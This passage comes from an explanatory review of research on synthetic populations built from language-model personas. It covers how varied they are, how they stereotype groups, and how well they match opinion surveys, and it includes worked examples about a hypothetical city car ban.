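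Schaeffer and colleagues still found real convergence. In their analysis, response pairs from the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as their own pairs with different ideas. They also used a model instead of embeddings to label what each response compared time to. Of 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models, 90% compared time to a river, as did 81% of 750 responses from 15 newer models.

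Neither team has a human baseline, so no one knows whether people's responses would be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some responses from crowd workers but discarded them, suspecting that language models had written most of them. People might also choose the river often, since it is an old and very common metaphor for time.

For someone collecting opinions, the rarer metaphors are the most interesting part of this work. Most of the 750 responses gave one metaphor for time, but 132 listed several. Of the 37 things the models compared time to, 26 appeared only in those lists. This fits the theory that a list includes answers that repeated requests for a single answer miss.

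Mixing models may still add variety. Singh and colleagues got their most varied responses by using several models, though some of that variety may have been style. The findings on metaphors and mottos also don't transfer directly to politics, where companies may train their models to handle disputes differently. But those findings do mean that a view shared by five models is not five independent pieces of evidence that people hold it.

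### A program that searches for varied people

All these experiments compare prompts that people wrote. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer to search for better ones. The team, at Google DeepMind, aimed for "support coverage", a synthetic population that spans all the traits and opinions people could have, including rare ones.

A persona generator is a short program that sends requests to a language model. It receives a topic and two or three scales on which people might differ. For the car ban, these might be support for the ban and trust in the council. The program works in two stages:

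1. The model writes brief descriptions of the people one after another and gives each a position on every scale. Because later descriptions can take account of earlier ones, this stage determines how varied the population is.
2. The model expands all the descriptions separately and at the same time, which saves time.

To score a program, the researchers had it create 25 personas for each questionnaire. A model answered as each persona on five-point scales, and the averages of its answers gave that persona's position in a space. For the car ban, the space would be a square, with strong support and low trust in the council at one corner.

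The 25 points were then scored on six measures of how well they filled the space. Coverage is the share of random points in the space that lie close to at least one persona, where "close" means within a radius at which 25 ideally spread personas would reach 99% coverage. The other five are the volume enclosed by the outermost personas, the average distance between personas, the smallest distance between any two, the size of the largest gap, and the divergence from a perfectly even spread.

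The search used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs through mutation and selection. In each of 500 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro altered the generator's code, and AlphaEvolve kept the versions that scored well. The researchers developed the generators on 40 questionnaires and held back ten, whose topics ranged from AI taking people's jobs in 2035 to Viking warriors in Valhalla.

They compared the result with four alternatives. In "diversity prompting", Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the same starting program once, with the same goal. Nemotron Personas is a ready-made set of 100,000 personas based on US demographic statistics. The Concordia method gives each persona formative memories from childhood onwards, and the simplest alternative gives it only a name. The last two columns of the table come from a comparison with real people.

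| Method | Coverage on the ten held-back questionnaires | Coverage of real personality scores | KL divergence from real scores (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 82% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Diversity prompting | 65% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron Personas | 73% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Concordia memories | 49% | 44.0% | 3.73 |
| Name only | 44% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The evolved generator beat every alternative on all the measures reported for the held-back questionnaires. It also kept its lead in coverage with 100 personas per topic, at 59% against 52% for diversity prompting. The figures for Nemotron are hard to reconcile between the two tests, because the average distance between its personas falls from 2.56 with 25 personas to 0.90 with 100, and an average distance shouldn't depend on the number of personas.

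A bigger problem is that the personas can include scores on the scales being tested. One persona, a former electrician called Elias, says "My AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91", and threat appraisal is one of the scales on the questionnaire he then answers. The test therefore partly measures whether a model can read a number in a description and choose matching answers. Nemotron's personas contain no such numbers, so the comparison with them is weak evidence of which set of people is more varied in general. Diversity prompting is the fairer comparison because it started from the same program and had the same goal.

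Paglieri and colleagues also tried the personas on a task where the range of reactions matters more than their frequency. The personas responded to two imaginary services, a meal-delivery app and an assistant for people moving to London, and a model extracted their complaints. For the two services, the evolved personas raised 77% and 79% of the problems found by any method, compared with 74% for each service with diversity prompting. They pointed out, for instance, that people in shared flats have limited fridge space and that some older customers need to order by landline. A wide population suits this task, but the total includes only problems that some synthetic person mentioned, and real customers may have others.

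### Does covering the range also give the right proportions?

The comparison with real people used the Big Five Inventory (a standard personality questionnaire) and 1,000 people's answers from an online test. As the table shows, the evolved personas covered more of the human range than the alternatives and matched the human distribution more closely. Only 2% of the evolved personas fell outside the range of the human answers. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that maximising coverage "is not at odds with density matching", where density means what this report calls prevalence.

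This is true when the starting population is much too narrow. Suppose 50% of residents want a ban with exemptions, 30% want no ban and 20% want an outright ban. If every persona wants exemptions, the total variation distance from the real shares is 0.5. Spreading the personas equally over the three views cuts it to 0.17. But if the real shares are 90%, 5% and 5%, personas who all want exemptions are off by only 0.1, and spreading them equally raises the error to 0.57. Whether widening improves the match therefore depends on how divided residents are, which is what a poll is meant to measure.

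Personality scores are a favourable case because people differ widely on all five traits. Even so, the evolved personas reached only about two-thirds of the coverage of a fresh sample of real people, and the result doesn't show how well the generator would match opinions on a particular dispute.

Paglieri and colleagues add that once a population covers the full range, one can "always" resample it to match any target. This is right in principle, but the target shares would still have to come from a survey of residents, and there are two further difficulties.

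When opinion is lopsided, weighting wastes most of an evenly spread population. If 30 personas hold the three views in equal numbers and the real shares are 90, 5 and 5%, the effective sample size is about 12. The personas also cover the range of opinion only on the scales along which the generator spread them. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 combinations of answers, so 25 or 100 personas can't include them all. Resampling could correct the level of support for the car ban but leave the personas' views on parking charges as wrong as before.

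### Where the results conflict, and what distance rewards

Yao found that long descriptions add little, yet the most successful evolved generators write long descriptions. The results probably differ because the descriptions contain different kinds of detail. Yao's middle levels add facts about a person's background, while the evolutionary search replaced childhood memories with beliefs, rules for making decisions and examples of how the person behaves. A persona that includes the person's views on the topic will produce more varied opinions than one that gives an income and a religion. Including those views is close to opinion-first generation, which chooses the position before the biography.

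The results on rewording also appear to conflict. A request for diverse perspectives barely changed Yao's scores, while Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on 15 models and found that all five increased variety on most of their measures. But the two experiments agree more than they seem to, because the strongest rewording, which began "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery", gave the model an occupation.

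But the results with the poet prompt also show that responses can grow further apart without expressing many more ideas. The prompt raised the effective number of dimensions along which a model's responses varied, from 17.4 to 28.9. When a model labelled the main idea of each response, the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The most common idea made up a smaller share of responses, but the share that the labelling model couldn't assign to any idea grew from 20% to about 40%. Some of the extra distance may therefore come from responses that were merely strange.

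A strange opinion can raise the mean pairwise distance more than a sensible new one. Suppose ten reasonable opinions on the car ban have a mean distance of 0.60, and an eleventh is added: "ban cars, because they frighten the statues". If it is 0.9 away from each of the others, the mean rises to 0.65. That increase is most of what Yao gained by giving every persona an occupation. A real resident's new and sensible reason, at the usual distance of 0.60, would leave the mean unchanged.

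Yao acknowledges that the measures could reward implausible or off-topic opinions. The six measures in the evolutionary search have the same problem, because they favour personas spread across the whole space, even in parts that match no real person. Paglieri and colleagues asked three models to judge 1,000 personas, and the models called 93 to 99% of them realistic. This check should catch incoherent personas, but a model can find a persona believable even if no one in the real population shares its opinion. A measure of validity would penalise implausible or off-topic opinions, but it requires a collection of real opinions on the same question, which neither Yao nor the evolutionary search used.

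## Analyses of stereotypes in the generated profiles

A list can cover the full range of opinions on the car ban and still pair each opinion with the kind of person most expected to hold it. Embedding distance won't reveal these stereotypes, so researchers have to read the profiles, or at least count the words in them.

### Words that mark a group

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, developed a way to find stereotypes without deciding in advance which ones to look for. It uses an idea from linguistics: a group is marked if people tend to name it and unmarked if they take it for granted. American writers often mention that someone is Black, for example, but rarely that someone is White. The method has four steps:

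1. A model writes personas for a marked group, from prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself."
2. The model writes personas for the unmarked groups, which in this study were White people and men.
3. For each word, a program compares the odds of finding it in the two sets of texts.
4. The program keeps the words whose difference is too large to be plausible as chance. For a group defined by both race and gender, such as Asian women, a word has to pass against White personas and against male personas.

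The fourth step uses a *z*-score, which is the difference between the logarithms of the two odds divided by the standard error of that difference. Suppose "resilient" appears 40 times in 9,000 words about wheelchair users and 10 times in 9,000 words about other residents. The difference in log-odds is about 1.39 and the standard error is √(1/40 + 1/10), or 0.35, so *z* is 3.9, above the threshold of 1.96. If the counts were 4 and 1, the ratio would be the same but *z* would be 1.2, and the program would ignore the word. The full method also adds word counts from the other texts, which makes the estimates for rare words more stable.

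Cheng and colleagues collected 2,700 personas from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, covering 15 combinations of race and gender. The words that distinguished personas of Asian women included "petite" and "delicate". For Latina women they included "vibrant" and "curvaceous", and for Black women "strength" and "resilience". White personas also had distinctive words, such as "blonde" and "freckles", but these mostly described appearance.

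The study also compared the generated personas with self-descriptions that Black and White Americans had written in response to similar prompts for earlier work by Kambhatla and colleagues in 2022. The generated personas contained a higher share of words from published lists of racial stereotypes than the human descriptions did. However, GPT-3.5's White personas contained more words from the Black list than its Black personas did, because the list included "tall" and "athletic". Because a fixed list can give odd results like this, Cheng and colleagues preferred to take the words from the texts themselves.

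Models newer than GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 have produced much the same words. Lutz, Sen and colleagues repeated the analysis in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) with five open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. "Resilience" still marked Black personas, "heritage" marked most of the groups that weren't White, and "faith" marked Middle Eastern ones. White men were now stereotyped too, with words such as "beer", "computer" and "outdoor".

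### How the wording of the prompt changes the person

Lutz and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether these stereotypes depend on how the prompt is worded. They assigned the persona in three ways: directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and as an interview in which the persona has already answered a question about race or gender. They also signalled the group in three ways: with an ordinary label, with a form-like description ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia". For each group, they collected 100 self-descriptions and 100 social media profiles with each of the nine resulting prompt types.

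Names and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in all five models. They also reduced the differences between groups in the number of marked words. Labels led some models to write in Spanish although the whole prompt was in English, which almost never happened with names. With labels, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group.

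Larger models didn't do better. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B had the most marked words and the least varied self-descriptions, while the small OLMo 2 7B did best.

A surname is a weaker signal of a group than a label, so a model given a surname may use fewer stereotypes simply because it hasn't recognized the group. Lutz and colleagues found cases in which a model misidentified the group. Given a surname common among Black Americans, it described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a history enthusiast from Paris. This profile avoids stereotypes of Black Americans only by not describing one, so it would be no use in a synthetic population of an American city. The interview format is the safer recommendation because it states the group openly and still reduces the number of marked words.

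### Measuring caricature

A marked word shows that two sets of personas differ, but not whether the difference is a distortion. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) tried to distinguish distortions from other differences by measuring caricature. They define a text as a caricature if a reader could tell which group the persona belongs to and the text exaggerates that group's defining traits at the expense of the topic.

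The first condition is the easier one to test. A model writes 100 comments on a topic as the persona and 100 as an unspecified "person". A program trains on 80% of the comments to tell the two sets apart, then classifies the rest. If it does no better than chance, the persona has made no detectable difference and can't be a caricature.

For the second condition, the model also writes as the persona with no topic at all. The words that distinguish these texts from the unspecified person's comments define a scale, with the topic at one end and the persona at the other. If *s* is a set of texts' average position on the scale, then

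exaggeration = (*s*_persona on topic − *s*_person on topic) ÷ (*s*_persona, no topic − *s*_person on topic)

A score of 0 means that the persona discusses the topic as anyone would, and a score of 1 means that the topic makes no difference to what the persona writes. Suppose the average position is −0.2 for an unspecified resident's comments on the car ban, 0.4 for a wheelchair user's texts with no topic, and 0.1 for a wheelchair user's comments on the ban. The wheelchair user's comments on the ban are 0.3 above the resident's, and the texts with no topic are 0.6 above them, so the exaggeration is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5.

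In simulated forum posts by GPT-4, the most exaggerated personas were nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative. When the topic was computers and electronics, for example, the nonbinary persona wrote mostly about identity, while a persona with no specified identity wrote about computers. Broad, uncontroversial topics, such as health, produced more caricature than specific or controversial ones. Contested questions should therefore be somewhat less prone to caricature. A question such as "Should the city ban cars from its centre?" gives a persona something definite to write about, so the model is less likely to fall back on the persona's identity.

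The score measures exaggeration against what the model writes about a group when given no topic, so it can miss a stereotype that appears in that text but doesn't dominate the comments. For example, GPT-4's simulated woman had a low score, but she praised her new vacuum cleaner when given no topic. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a text can avoid caricature and still contain stereotypes. The score also doesn't account for whether an identity is relevant to the topic. A wheelchair user has good reason to bring up access when discussing a car ban, but doing so would probably raise the score.

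### When the stereotype is a compliment

Almost none of the words these methods find are insults. In *Marked Personas*, GPT-4's personas had an average sentiment score of 0.83 and GPT-3.5's had an average of 0.93, measured automatically on a scale from −1 to 1. None of the top marked words was negative, so a filter for hostile language would miss all of them.

Cheng and colleagues argue that flattering stereotypes still do harm. If nearly every Black woman in a set of personas is strong and resilient, the set leaves out those who are bored, shy or comfortably off. They also cite research linking the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health, since it expects Black women to bear hardship. That research concerns people's lives rather than synthetic personas, so it is a plausible guess that reading such a persona does harm. The stereotype distorts a synthetic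 population more directly, because a simulated resident who copes with everything won't complain that the new bus stop is too far away.

Deliberately reversing a stereotype can cause the same problem. In GPT-3.5's profiles, "independent" was a distinctive word only for women, and "leader" only for Black personas. Cheng and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to reduce bias caused this, but they couldn't check because OpenAI hadn't published its methods. People usually mention a trait when they think it needs mentioning, so singling out women as independent implies that independence is unusual in a woman.

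In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used human judgment instead of word counts to identify stereotypes. They studied Persona-L, which draws on published accounts of real lives to generate personas of people with Down syndrome for designers to talk to. Ten caregivers and specialists, including speech therapists, each created three personas, chatted with one and marked anything that seemed stereotypical.

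The participants found much of the content accurate, such as the use of visual schedules at school or a liking for Taylor Swift. They complained mainly that the personas were cheerful about everything. One participant said that "everything has an exclamation point". The stereotype that people with Down syndrome are always happy leaves out the bad days and bad moods they have like everyone else. The personas also spoke in long, polished paragraphs, which one participant said sounded like someone applying for a job.

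The limits of Persona-L's stereotype detector show how hard these problems are to catch automatically. The developers trained it partly on 30 hand-labelled sentences about Down syndrome and 500 more that GPT-4 wrote from them. It scored 99% (on a measure that combines precision and recall) in detecting stereotypes about Down syndrome, but the test set had only 34 such stereotypes. The detector also judges one sentence at a time, so it can miss a stereotype created by the tone of a whole conversation, in which each sentence, such as "I love music!", is harmless on its own.

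The participants didn't always agree with the system, or with one another, about what counts as a stereotype. The persona-creation menu stopped at age 40 because the underlying accounts covered people aged 10 to 40, but participants took the limit to imply that people with Down syndrome die young. One participant thought "waiter" was an unrealistic job for most people with the condition, a judgment that someone else might call a stereotype. Wu and colleagues interviewed nobody with Down syndrome, so the study can't show which of these objections people with the condition would share.

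### From answers to a person

Most of these studies ask a model to describe a member of a named group, whereas opinion-first generation asks it to describe someone who would hold a given view. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *The Personality Trap*, although they started from personality rather than opinion. They gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires, each with 24 yes-or-no answers, and asked for a description of the person behind each one, including gender, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation. GPT-4o had filled in the questionnaires for an earlier study, so there were no real respondents to compare the descriptions with.

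The researchers then changed the answers so that every questionnaire had the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour, and asked the model to generate the profiles again. The table gives averages over several runs.

| Model | Women | White | LGBTQ+ | LGBTQ+ with maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 99% | 30% | 94% |
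| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 3% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 89% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 99% | under 1% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first three columns of figures show that the questionnaire answers determined little about the personas. Depending on the model, between 0 and 91% of the personas generated from the same 826 questionnaires were women. Most of the personas lived in large American cities such as Chicago and New York, neither of which is close to 99% White, and no persona was Muslim or Jewish. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on variety in model output, calls this erasure, which happens when a prompt doesn't specify a group and models converge on the majority, so that minorities disappear. The review classifies stereotyping as a separate fault because it distorts the groups that do appear.

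The last column shows stereotyping in two of the models. With maximum psychoticism, 89% of GPT-4o's personas and 97% of Claude's were nonbinary. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links high psychoticism to being LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models treat these identities as a symptom. A milder explanation is that the models may have been describing unconventional people rather than aggressive ones, since the psychoticism scale includes questions about following rules and about whether marriage is out of date.

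Even so, the numbers are far too high. Suppose 2% of a population is nonbinary, and nonbinary people are three times as likely as others to give the unconventional answers. They would make up about 6% of the people who give those answers, not 89%. This is the error to expect if a model chooses the most telling label instead of the most probable one.

Other shifts in the personas match the direction of published findings. For example, raising neuroticism increased the share of women in Claude's personas, and women score higher on that trait on average. But the share rose from 88% to 98%, and a higher average among women doesn't mean that nearly everyone with high neuroticism is a woman. All five models are at least two years old, and three of them barely connected psychoticism with LGBTQ+ identity. The test would be easy to repeat on current models, and replacing the personality answers with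 opinions would test opinion-first generation directly.

### What models invent from three facts

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, tested much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They studied assistants that remember their users. They did not study synthetic populations, but the problem resembles expanding a thin persona. Each of the 150 invented users had a profile of 15 attributes, but the model received only three facts about each user. One user's three facts were a job as a software engineer, a rock climbing trip last weekend and a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. The model then did six tasks for the user, such as choosing a birthday present, writing a dating profile and describing the user's home.

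Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted 143,616 claims about the users into four kinds. A grounded claim repeats a fact, and a reasonable one makes one sensible inference from it. A stereotyped claim relies on the user's group or occupation; one example is that a software engineer's flat has a modern, functional design. A fabricated claim has no basis. A person labelled 400 of the claims and agreed with Claude 95% of the time on whether a claim was acceptable, meaning grounded or reasonable.

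On average, 41.6% of the claims were stereotyped or fabricated (10.5% stereotyped and 31.1% fabricated), and the 12 models ranged from 35 to 49%. The total depended heavily on the task, at 58% for describing a home, which nobody could do from three such facts, and 27% for choosing a present. Fabrication isn't a fault in itself in a synthetic population, since the model is supposed to invent people. Stereotypes matter more, and they were most common in the home descriptions, at about 20% of claims. There the model had no information about the home and had to guess, as it must when expanding a persona.

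Sun and colleagues divided the users into three groups of 50. Stereotypical users fit common expectations, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Counter-stereotypical users defy them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits, lifts weights and listens to death metal. Neutral users neither fit nor defy these expectations.

| Users | Stereotyped claims | Fabricated claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
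| Stereotypical | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Counter-stereotypical | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

Counter-stereotypical users had the lowest total with all 12 models, probably because their facts often show that they don't fit the stereotype. The kindergarten teacher mentions both a scarf he has knitted and a 500-pound deadlift, which gives a model less reason to rely on its associations with kindergarten teachers. Two details that suggest different stereotypes may protect against stereotyping better than a longer description in which every detail fits the same one.

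The counter-stereotypical users receive fewer stereotyped claims, but their profiles aren't necessarily more accurate. The judge assessed only whether the three facts supported each claim, so the total includes stereotypes that happened to be right. Because these users were designed to fit stereotypes less well, each stereotyped claim about them is more likely to be wrong.

A small pilot suggests that such guesses also accumulate. Over eight rounds of conversation with each of two users, GPT-5.5's notes grew to an average of 125 inferred attributes. It recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one user in the second round and kept that entry after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The models had instructions to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, which encouraged the growth, though the message about the visit arguably did contradict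 the entry. Prompts for expanding personas can also include a request for consistency, so an early stereotype may remain through every later round.

### Asking members of the group

Word counts and judges can find patterns, but they can't show how members of a group would describe themselves. Wang and colleagues therefore recruited 3,200 Americans to answer questions such as "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?" Some answered as themselves, and others, from outside the group, answered as they imagined a member would. For each of 16 identities, the researchers collected 100 answers of each kind and 100 from each of four models speaking as that identity. They checked whether each model's answers were closer in meaning and wording to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

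When asked about life in America, models speaking as a person with impaired vision gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). The same was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for nonbinary people and 23 of 24 for White people. On political questions, it was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for nonbinary people but only 15 of 48 for White people. When the task was judging whether a message was toxic, identity made little difference to anyone's answers, and the models' answers were no longer significantly closer to the imitations.

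Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text. Writers seldom state their own identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from a sighted writer. This is plausible, but the comparison allows another explanation. The outsiders and the models were both told to speak as a member of the group, while the members answered as themselves. Anyone asked to play a blind person will probably mention blindness, whatever they have read. Under either explanation, the result shows that a persona prompt produces a performance of an identity, which is a problem for a synthetic population.

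Replacing the label with a name, such as Darnell Pierre, usually brought the answers for Black men and women closer to those of real members of these groups, but a gap remained. This supports the finding on names by Lutz and colleagues, who did not compare their personas with people from the group. It also makes it less likely that names work only by hiding the group, at least for these identities.

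The same answers also flattened the groups, varying less than the answers of group members for almost every identity and measure. When the researchers placed each answer on a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically fell on only three of the points. Asked about life as a nonbinary person, models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns. Nonbinary participants raised other matters, such as who "qualifies" as nonbinary, and one used both "he" and "they" as pronouns.

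Flattening may affect some groups more than others. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes 2024 comparisons by Lee and colleagues in which models wrote more uniform texts about socially subordinate groups than about dominant ones, particularly when the groups differed by race. Lutz and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. Self-descriptions by nonbinary personas were the least varied, those by Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were less varied than those by other racial groups, and those by men were among the most varied. A synthetic population could therefore show wide disagreement among men and almost none among nonbinary people, even when the real groups are equally divided.

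Wang and colleagues also question whether researchers need to specify race or gender if they only want a wide range of answers. They had models answer as people with different star signs, personality types, political leanings or randomly chosen hobbies and habits. For every model, at least one of these alternatives produced as wide a range as the demographic identities, or wider. This fits Yao's finding that adding demographic details to an occupation helps little or not at all. If the goal is only a wide range of answers, leaving out race and gender removes one source of stereotypes, apparently without narrowing the range.

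### When the difference is real

Leaving them out doesn't work if the aim is to represent a population, because some groups do differ. Disabled residents may well raise access more often than others, and a set of personas without this difference would then be inaccurate. Any method that compares generated texts only with other generated texts can show that a model treats two groups differently, but not whether it should.

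Lutz and colleagues treat self-descriptions and survey answers as separate tasks. They argue that self-descriptions shouldn't differ by race or gender alone, because there is little evidence that real ones do, especially among marginalised people. They expect survey answers to differ, and compare those differences with real data. The distinction is sensible, but they presume that real self-descriptions don't differ rather than measuring whether they do. Some marked words, such as "blonde" for White women, describe real differences in appearance. Reducing differences between self-descriptions can also conflict with matching real survey answers. With OLMo 2 7B, the model that best matched those answers, an interview that stated the group directly gave a slightly closer match than one that used a name, although names are good at reducing marked words.

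Suppose 40% of disabled residents mention access when asked about the car ban, compared with 10% of other residents. If the personas mention it at the same rates, the model has reproduced the difference exactly, but the marked-words test would still flag "access" given enough personas. The test would also flag the word if 95% of the disabled personas mentioned it, which would be a stereotype. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only by comparing the personas with the residents' own answers. Those answers would also show what the other 60% of disabled residents talk about, which is just as important for the personas to reflect.

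Checking opinion-first profiles for stereotypes requires data that start from an opinion and show who holds it. To tell whether Frank is a stereotype, a researcher would need to find out who actually wants to keep the centre open to cars because the shops depend on drivers, and how many of those people own a shop. The human answers that Wang and colleagues collected and the self-descriptions behind *Marked Personas* both start from an identity, so they don't show who holds a given viewpoint.

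## Comparisons of synthetic populations with opinion surveys

Opinion surveys record who their respondents are as well as what they think, so comparing a synthetic population with a survey can show whether it gives each position the right share of support, both overall and within particular groups. Most surveys don't ask for reasons, so they test prevalence better than coverage. A synthetic city could match a poll on the car ban exactly and still leave out most of the residents' arguments.

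### What happens as a model writes more of the persona

A synthetic population can go wrong when a model writes the personas or when a model answers questions as them. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* isolates the first step. The researchers drew 1,000 people for each US state from Census Bureau data and described them at four levels:

1. The census fields alone: age, sex, race and state. No model writes anything.
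2. Objective details, such as income, education and occupation. A model picks most of these from fixed categories.
3. Subjective details, such as political affiliation and hobbies, which the model writes in its own words.
4. A free description, which the model writes from the census fields without a template.

Six models with downloadable weights generated about a million personas in total. To simulate a poll, the researchers gave a model one persona and one multiple-choice question at a time, then counted the answers it chose.

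They began with the 2024 presidential election, using Llama 3.1 70B both to write the personas and to vote as them. Personas based only on census data came closest to the real result. The simulated vote moved left as the model wrote more of each persona. With free-form descriptions, every state voted Democratic, whereas Donald Trump actually won 31 of the 50 states. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also moved left, although the models had probably seen those results in training.

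The party label may explain much of this. Argyle and colleagues' results suggested that GPT-3 relied heavily on it to predict votes, and at the third level the model starts generating the label itself. The paper's sample persona is a 27-year-old Chinese American data analyst in Manhattan, whom the model made a liberal, an atheist and a Democrat. He is believable, but if the model assigns the same party to most people like him, that label will largely determine their simulated votes.

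The method of counting probably enlarged the swing. Argyle and colleagues averaged the probability of each vote, whereas in this study each persona casts one vote for the candidate the model chooses. Always choosing the likelier candidate turns a narrow lead into a landslide, as in the example of the two groups. But the census-only votes, counted the same way, came much closer to reality, so the counting can't explain the whole drift.

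The researchers also had each model answer as the personas that the other models had written, and they found the same bias. An appendix describes an exception, Yi-34B, which leaned substantially to the right when it simulated the 2020 election, so their description of the bias as universal is too strong. Rewording the prompts to encourage neutrality made no substantial difference.

The drift extended beyond elections. As models wrote more of the description, the personas increasingly preferred an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper ordinary one, a degree in the humanities to one in science or engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The researchers had no human answers to these questions, so they could not tell whether the extra text moved the personas' tastes closer to the public's or further away.

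To look for a cause, the researchers ran the profiles through TextBlob, a program that rates how positive and how subjective a text is. Both ratings rose as models added detail, and the free descriptions were significantly more positive than the rest. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common, while words about hardship were absent. The researchers think this cheerful, emotional tone skews the answers, particularly on social issues.

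This explanation is incomplete, since cheerful people aren't obviously more likely to be Democrats. A researcher could test it directly by rewriting the same personas in a flatter tone, without changing their party or job, and checking whether their votes change. The lack of hardship in the personas could matter more for questions about money, such as a rise in bus fares.

### The alignment score

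To measure how far the simulated answers were from the real ones, the researchers used a score from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*:

alignment = 1 − W(simulated shares, real shares)

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures what share of people would have to change their answer, and by how many steps, to turn one set of shares into the other. It suits questions whose answers have an order. On the car ban, moving 30% of people from "no ban" to "ban with exemptions" takes one step, while moving them to "outright ban" takes two. Dividing by two, the largest possible number of steps, keeps the distance between 0 and 1.

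| Population | Outright ban | Ban with exemptions | No ban | Total variation distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 20% | 50% | 30% | | |
| First simulation | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Second simulation | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Third simulation | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first two simulations are equally wrong by total variation distance. The alignment score penalises the second more, because that simulation turns opponents of the ban into its strongest supporters.

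The score can wrongly favour homogenised opinions. In the third simulation, everyone gives the middle answer, yet it scores higher than the second simulation, which includes two of the three positions. This happens because the middle answer is never far from the other two. High scores are also easy to get when there are only two options. If 40% of a state votes Democratic and the simulation gives 60%, it predicts the wrong winner but still scores 0.80.

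Santurkar and colleagues built their test, OpinionQA, from surveys by the Pew Research Center. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* used the first 500 OpinionQA questions to compare answers from the four levels of persona with real answers. The level mattered more on some topics than on others.

### Synthetic copies of real respondents

If invented details cause the drift, a possible remedy is to use digital twins, which are synthetic respondents each modelled on a particular real person. In a study published on September 30, 2026, the Pew Research Center compared surveys of digital twins with its own polls. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

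*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, reports the size of the error in what is probably the same study. The study covered nearly 300 questions from three recent questionnaires of the American Trends Panel, Pew's standing panel of US adults. The share of synthetic respondents giving an answer was off by about 12 percentage points on average. A random sample of about ten people would be off by a similar amount on a question that divides people evenly. An error of that size on the car ban could change the share who want exemptions from 50% to 38% or 62%.

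A model that gives each person the most common answer in their group can produce both the exaggerated group differences and the nearly universal answers that Smith reports from the Pew study, though the two seem to conflict. Suppose that, on two yes-or-no questions, 60% of cyclists and 45% of car owners support the car ban, while 70% of cyclists and 55% of car owners want cheaper buses. The real gap is 15 points on both questions, but the model would show a gap of 100 points on the car ban and none on cheaper buses, which everyone would want.

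| Question | Cyclists, real | Car owners, real | Cyclists, synthetic | Car owners, synthetic | Synthetic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars | 60% | 45% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Cheaper buses | 70% | 55% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

If a model always gives a group's most common answer to a two-option question, it widens the gap between groups whose majorities disagree and removes the gap between groups whose majorities agree. A researcher who checked only one of these cases would conclude either that the model exaggerates group differences or that it ignores them. These errors may have other causes, and a model that sometimes gives a group's less common answer would make smaller errors of both kinds.

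The same review also describes work with better results, in which models predicted the overall shares in several Pew surveys more accurately than simple guesses, such as an equal split or the historical average, but got partisan differences wrong. Accuracy may depend on how familiar the question is. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, which Morris, Leff and Enns wrote for a firm with a commercial interest in human respondents, reports errors of about 2 points on approval of President Trump and up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

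Studies disagree about how well language models represent demographic groups. *Missing the Margins*, by Sen, Lutz and colleagues, reviewed 211 papers on the subject and found that 29% reached positive conclusions. Results from the same prompt can also change over time. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, an early test of ChatGPT, found significant differences over three months.

### Republicans, vaccines and people with no opinion

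The Pew Research Center reports that its own research and that of others has found that AI estimates represent Republican viewpoints less well than Democratic ones and understate how much the public disagrees.

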